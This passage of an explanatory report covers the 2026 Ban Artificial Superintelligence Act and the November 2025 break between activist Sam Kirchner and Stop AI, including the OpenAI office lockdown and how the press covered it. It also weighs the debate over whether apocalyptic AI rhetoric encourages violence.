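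In September 2026 Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, then introduced a bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That covers AGI in the usual sense, so on this point the bill comes close to what Kirchner wanted. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. But the bill would only pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which companies could apply for approval. Neither Sanders's announcement nor the sponsors' summary mentions Stop AI.

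Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who thought "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

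Reason objects that the bill would also ban any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors themselves say today's models can do that, so the bill could outlaw systems already in use, although Casar said it would not pause all AI.

The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but Democrats won control in the November midterms. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported that the bill was gaining support, though moderate Democrats had yet to commit. Birenbaum (2026), in *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*, reports that Casar has a weekly meeting with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, which will give him regular access to the new leadership. Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive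 self-improvement, which might attract some Republicans. The full bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could veto either bill.

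## How did Kirchner's time at Stop AI end, and how has the press described Kirchner?

Kirchner's break with Stop AI began with a disagreement about how frightening the group's message should be. On 28 October 2025, according to The Atlantic, the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko and had joined earlier that year. Until then Stop AI had used slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All". Hall thought such slogans put people off. He told The Daily Californian, as quoted by Morgan, that when people get too scared "they just kind of shut down". Kirchner preferred the gloomier message, and Hall told The Atlantic he thought the change had made Kirchner feel betrayed.

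### The break, 16 to 21 November 2025

Most of what is known about the next few days comes from Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn, Kirchner's co-defendant, who both spoke to The Atlantic. They said that on Sunday 16 November a planning meeting fell apart over the wording of material for a demonstration. Kirchner walked out, saying he would go ahead with his own idea alone.

Hall said that Kirchner confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's money, and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kaufmyn was not there, and The Atlantic could not reach Kirchner for comment. According to Stop AI's public statement, which Techdirt reproduces, Kirchner "accepted responsibility" when members met him later. This supports Hall's account, although the statement comes from his own group.

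According to Hall, Kirchner was apologetic that Monday but frustrated by the movement's slow progress, and said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Hall and Kaufmyn said that members then called the San Francisco police, but nothing came of the call. The group dealt with the matter privately for the next few days.

Stop AI says it expelled Kirchner but does not give the date. Its notice for a press conference on Friday 21 November still listed him among "three members of the group" who were about to stand trial, though the organisers may have written it before he left. Just before 4 a.m. that Friday, Kirchner posted on X, "I am no longer part of Stop AI," which could describe either a resignation or an expulsion.

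Kirchner then missed that day's court hearing, and Judge Evangelista issued the bench warrant. KQED ties the warrant to the missed hearing on the protest charges, not to the alleged assault or any threat. Stop AI members went looking for Kirchner, could not find him, and contacted the police again. They also warned the AI companies.

Shortly before 11 a.m., police received a 911 call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices, according to crime-tracking app records cited by WIRED. That afternoon, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. An internal chat message said the man had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The company circulated three pictures of him and told staff to remove their badges when they left and to avoid clothing with the OpenAI logo. But a senior member of its security team wrote that there was "no indication of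 active threat activity". WIRED did not publish the suspect's name, but Stop AI named him in the statement that KQED dates to the following day.

### Did Kirchner threaten to kill anyone?

In early December, the San Francisco Standard reported that police had warned that Kirchner could be armed and dangerous. According to the Standard, which Techdirt quotes, callers had told police that Kirchner threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". The Atlantic reported that callers also said he had threatened to buy high-powered weapons. Stop AI, however, said it was "unaware of any specific threat that has been issued", and Hall said he knew of no direct threat.

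The Atlantic says that Kirchner's colleagues placed the 911 calls. If so, people in Stop AI told the police about threats to kill while the group told the public that it knew of none. One member may have heard something that Hall and whoever wrote the statement had not. Or a frightened caller may have described what Kirchner might do, and a dispatcher or officer may have recorded it as something Kirchner had said. Stop AI also had a reason to play down the danger in public, because an explicit death threat by a co-founder would have damaged a group that had promised never to turn violent. Recordings of the calls might resolve the conflict, but none of the reports quotes one at any length.

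It is also unclear how many independent sources there were. Stop AI said it had notified security at the major AI companies, so OpenAI's internal warning may have repeated what the group told it. The police based their alert on what callers told them. All three warnings may therefore have come from one small circle of colleagues, who relied partly on what Kirchner had said to Hall.

The claim about a weapon became stronger as people repeated it. Hall told The Atlantic that, given Kirchner's demeanour, he had worried about "what he might use that money on". Stop AI's statement described a fear that Kirchner "might procure a weapon", but said the group had not believed he had one or could get one. According to a police scanner recording described by WIRED, he might already have bought weapons. City Journal then wrote that Hall had refused to let Kirchner buy a weapon with the group's funds,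 and Transformer gave a similar version. Both reported Hall's suspicion about the money as Kirchner's known purpose. No published report shows that Kirchner bought a weapon, or that he told Hall he wanted the money for one.

Kirchner did not go on to attack OpenAI. In April 2026, Goldman wrote that he was still missing. When Kaufmyn's trial was about to begin, Gazetteer SF reported that nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since he vanished. Asked about him at a press conference that day, Kaufmyn appealed to him on the livestream to get in touch, saying "we can all learn from our past mistakes". Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. The reports mention no criminal charge over the alleged assault or threats.

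### The organiser with the bullhorn

Before November 2025, reporters mostly sought quotes from Kirchner. VentureBeat, Campbell and The Daily Beast portrayed him as an organiser with an alarming message who openly broke minor laws and explained why.

Unlike most of the later coverage, this coverage is based on direct contact with Kirchner. It is good evidence of what he said in public, but it contains almost nothing about his temper or how he treated colleagues. A reporter who spends a few minutes with a speaker at a protest is unlikely to learn about either, so the omission doesn't show that Kirchner changed suddenly in November.

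In December 2025, KQED reported the warrant and the lockdown alongside the photograph of Kirchner with the bullhorn and an interview from February. It cited Stop AI as the source for the claim of assault and reported the threats only as what the authorities believed. It did not try to explain Kirchner's character.

### Colleagues' accounts after the break

The Atlantic published the fullest account of Kirchner as a person about two weeks after the lockdown. Friends and allies told the magazine they had believed Kirchner's many public commitments to nonviolence. They also said he could be "hotheaded and dogmatic". One colleague spoke of "an intensity" and recalled sometimes urging him to tone it down, because Stop AI would need mass support.

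These people had worked with Kirchner, so their descriptions deserve more weight than those of writers who never met him. But they spoke after the alleged assault, when a habit of arguing hard might have looked more ominous than it had at the time. Hall and Kaufmyn also had the group's reputation to protect. Still, The Atlantic's sources said that Kirchner had been sincere about nonviolence and that they were looking for him every day. This mixture makes the portrait more believable than a wholly hostile or wholly loyal one.

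Morgan's February 2026 article for UnHerd draws on interviews with Reichstadter and Kaufmyn and is sympathetic to the activists. But Morgan is less careful than The Atlantic about the alleged assault, writing that Kirchner "struck Yakko several times in the head" without attributing the claim to Hall.

Other outlets relied on other publications' reporting. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed* takes its account of the case mainly from The Atlantic, but drops the word "allegedly" and writes that Kirchner "beat up" Hall. Its headline says police warned that Kirchner was armed, whereas the Standard reported a warning that he could be. Futurism also calls him "on the run and hiding from police". Kirchner was missing and a judge had ordered his arrest, but nobody quoted in the article knew where he was or why he had gone. The headline suggests that he was dangerous,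 but further down the article reports that members of Stop AI did not consider him a danger to the public.

### The case for radicalisation

City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, used the strongest language, calling Kirchner "an actual would-be assassin, perhaps armed". The article cites no interviews and relies on Stop AI's statement, the 911 call and Kirchner's earlier public remarks. It acknowledges that it was unclear whether the man in the 911 call was Kirchner, which is hard to reconcile with the word "actual". Its description of him as "a disaffected young man" fixated on extreme violence is also the writer's interpretation of a few quotations and a job history.

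The article's timing is also wrong. According to the article, Kirchner vanished two days after the alleged assault, but by Hall's dates the gap was nearly five days, and Stop AI says it was in contact with him on the Thursday evening. The error matters because the longer interval included an apology and several days when the group thought the situation was under control.

City Journal describes a Stop AI protest at which somebody dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man, and cites it as evidence that the group's protests were steeped in violence. The scene was lurid, but the robot was the killer, and the protesters were accusing OpenAI of endangering people, not acting out an attack on its staff.

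City Journal theorises that a righteous assassin needs a grievance, an ideology that justifies violence, and friends who look the other way. It credits Stop AI with not looking the other way, since the group publicised Kirchner's disappearance and alerted the police. So by City Journal's account the third condition was missing, and it was probably the one that other people could do most about.

Weiss-Blatt's article in Techdirt has much more evidence behind it. Weiss-Blatt had followed Stop AI for a long time, had kept copies of deleted recordings, and found the notice for the 21 November press conference. The article quotes the group extensively, but it is weak in how it connects the quotes. Weiss-Blatt went back through old posts and interviews after the lockdown to look for what led to it, and by then remarks that had seemed merely dramatic in 2024 looked like warning signs. The same search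 might turn up similar remarks from a loud activist who never hurt anyone.

Weiss-Blatt already held this view of the group in December 2024, when a tweet by Weiss-Blatt asked whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", after the American who killed people with mail bombs in a campaign against technology. The comparison implied murder, and Kirchner is not known to have attacked anyone at an AI company, though a supporter of Weiss-Blatt could call it a good prediction because the lockdown came within a year.

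Weiss-Blatt attributes the most violent quotation in the Techdirt article to Reichstadter, who reportedly wrote in a September 2024 post that, if AGI developers were treated in proportion to the danger they posed, "many would have a bullet put through their head". The post is a fair reason to distrust the group's assurances about its tone, but it is weaker evidence about Kirchner, whose quoted remarks from 2024 were about going to jail, prosecuting executives and being willing to die.

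City Journal, Techdirt and Futurism all mention the Zizians, a small group whose members worried about AI and who have been implicated in several killings. City Journal says those killings had no immediate connection with AI activism, and Futurism says they had nothing to do with AI. Given this, the comparison makes Kirchner's story sound more menacing but adds little evidence.

### Does apocalyptic language lead to violence?

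Weiss-Blatt argues that if people believe AI is about to kill everyone, almost any act that might prevent it will seem justified. A group that keeps repeating the prediction makes the threat feel more urgent, and a young person looking for a purpose may act on that reasoning even though the leaders never would. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that this can happen "even without explicit calls for violence".

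Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who knew Kirchner, made a similar point from a very different position. Transformer reports that Torres is a prominent critic of the AI safety movement but supports Stop AI, and appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast. Earlier in 2025 Torres had warned that people in the effective altruism community might start talking about using force against AGI, but the person accused that November came from the group Torres supported. Torres denounced Kirchner's alleged actions, and told The Atlantic that somebody can hold an apocalyptic view and stay committed to nonviolence, but that the view inclines people to think "maybe any measure might be justifiable". Torres also said apocalyptic rhetoric was everywhere in Silicon Valley. Torres thus spreads responsibility more widely than Weiss-Blatt does, to include company leaders who talk about the end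 of the world while building the technology.

Remmelt Ellen, who advised Stop AI, replied that many people have the same fears and would never consider violence. This is true, and it shows that fear of extinction isn't enough to make someone violent. But the fear could make violence ten times as likely and still leave almost everyone who has it peaceful. Testing this would require comparing people who have the fear with similar people who don't, and neither side offers such a comparison. Kirchner's case can't provide one, especially since the alleged threats are in dispute.

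In a post on X that Morgan quotes, Ellen did tell people to "act with care" and to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. This fits Ellen's earlier doubts about short deadlines. A warning that AI might eventually cause extinction leaves time for laws and elections, which look useless if the deadline is only a year or two away. Calling particular executives murderers, as Stop AI's members sometimes did, also gives people a target. A campaign could drop both the deadline and the accusation and still argue for a ban.

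This would probably not satisfy Weiss-Blatt, who considers the extinction claims misleading as well as dangerous. Much of the disagreement is about whether they are misleading. If the claims are baseless, the campaign risks provoking someone for no benefit. But if the risk is anywhere near Hinton's 10% to 20%, people need to hear about it, and campaigners should respond to the possibility that a few will react badly by choosing their words carefully rather than keeping quiet.

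Other groups quickly distanced themselves from Kirchner. PauseAI said it had "no affiliation with him or his organization", according to Morgan, and PauseAI US "categorically" condemned violence and threats of violence. John Sherman, the podcast host who had interviewed Kirchner in 2024, publicly begged him not to do anything violent and said violence would "fail miserably". Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, had parted ways with Sherman earlier that year after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks.

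Stop AI's statement drew criticism too. It disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms", but also told him that, as far as the group knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". It ended with a promise that "We WILL win". One reader discussing WIRED's report online found the slogan inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety, and thought Kirchner should never work on AI issues again. Another took the remark about the line to mean only that he had not yet done serious harm. The group was trying both to reassure OpenAI's staff and to persuade Kirchner to come back, and a sentence that suited one purpose could sound callous for the other.

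Under Hall, Stop AI kept the softer message that Kirchner had opposed. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group now talked more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses, because "we don't want the message to be all doom". At a vigil outside City Hall at the end of 2025, members prayed for the lives of people who work at AI companies.

### The attack on Altman's home

The argument resumed in April 2026, after someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. Goldman reports that the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Goldman reports no link between him and Kirchner, but the article retells Kirchner's story as background, and in it Weiss-Blatt cites the November lockdown as one of the "warning signs".

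Both protest groups said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over two years. None explicitly called for violence, though one from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after he was told firmly that it would. If the allegations against him are true, his case is better evidence than Kirchner's that somebody drawn to these groups can turn to violence, and it is also evidence that a group can enforce its rules and still not prevent this.

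Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns could breed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that peaceful organising gives people "something other than violence to do". That may well be true of many members, but Kirchner had spent more than a year organising peaceful blockades, and according to Hall he gave up on nonviolence because he thought it wasn't working.
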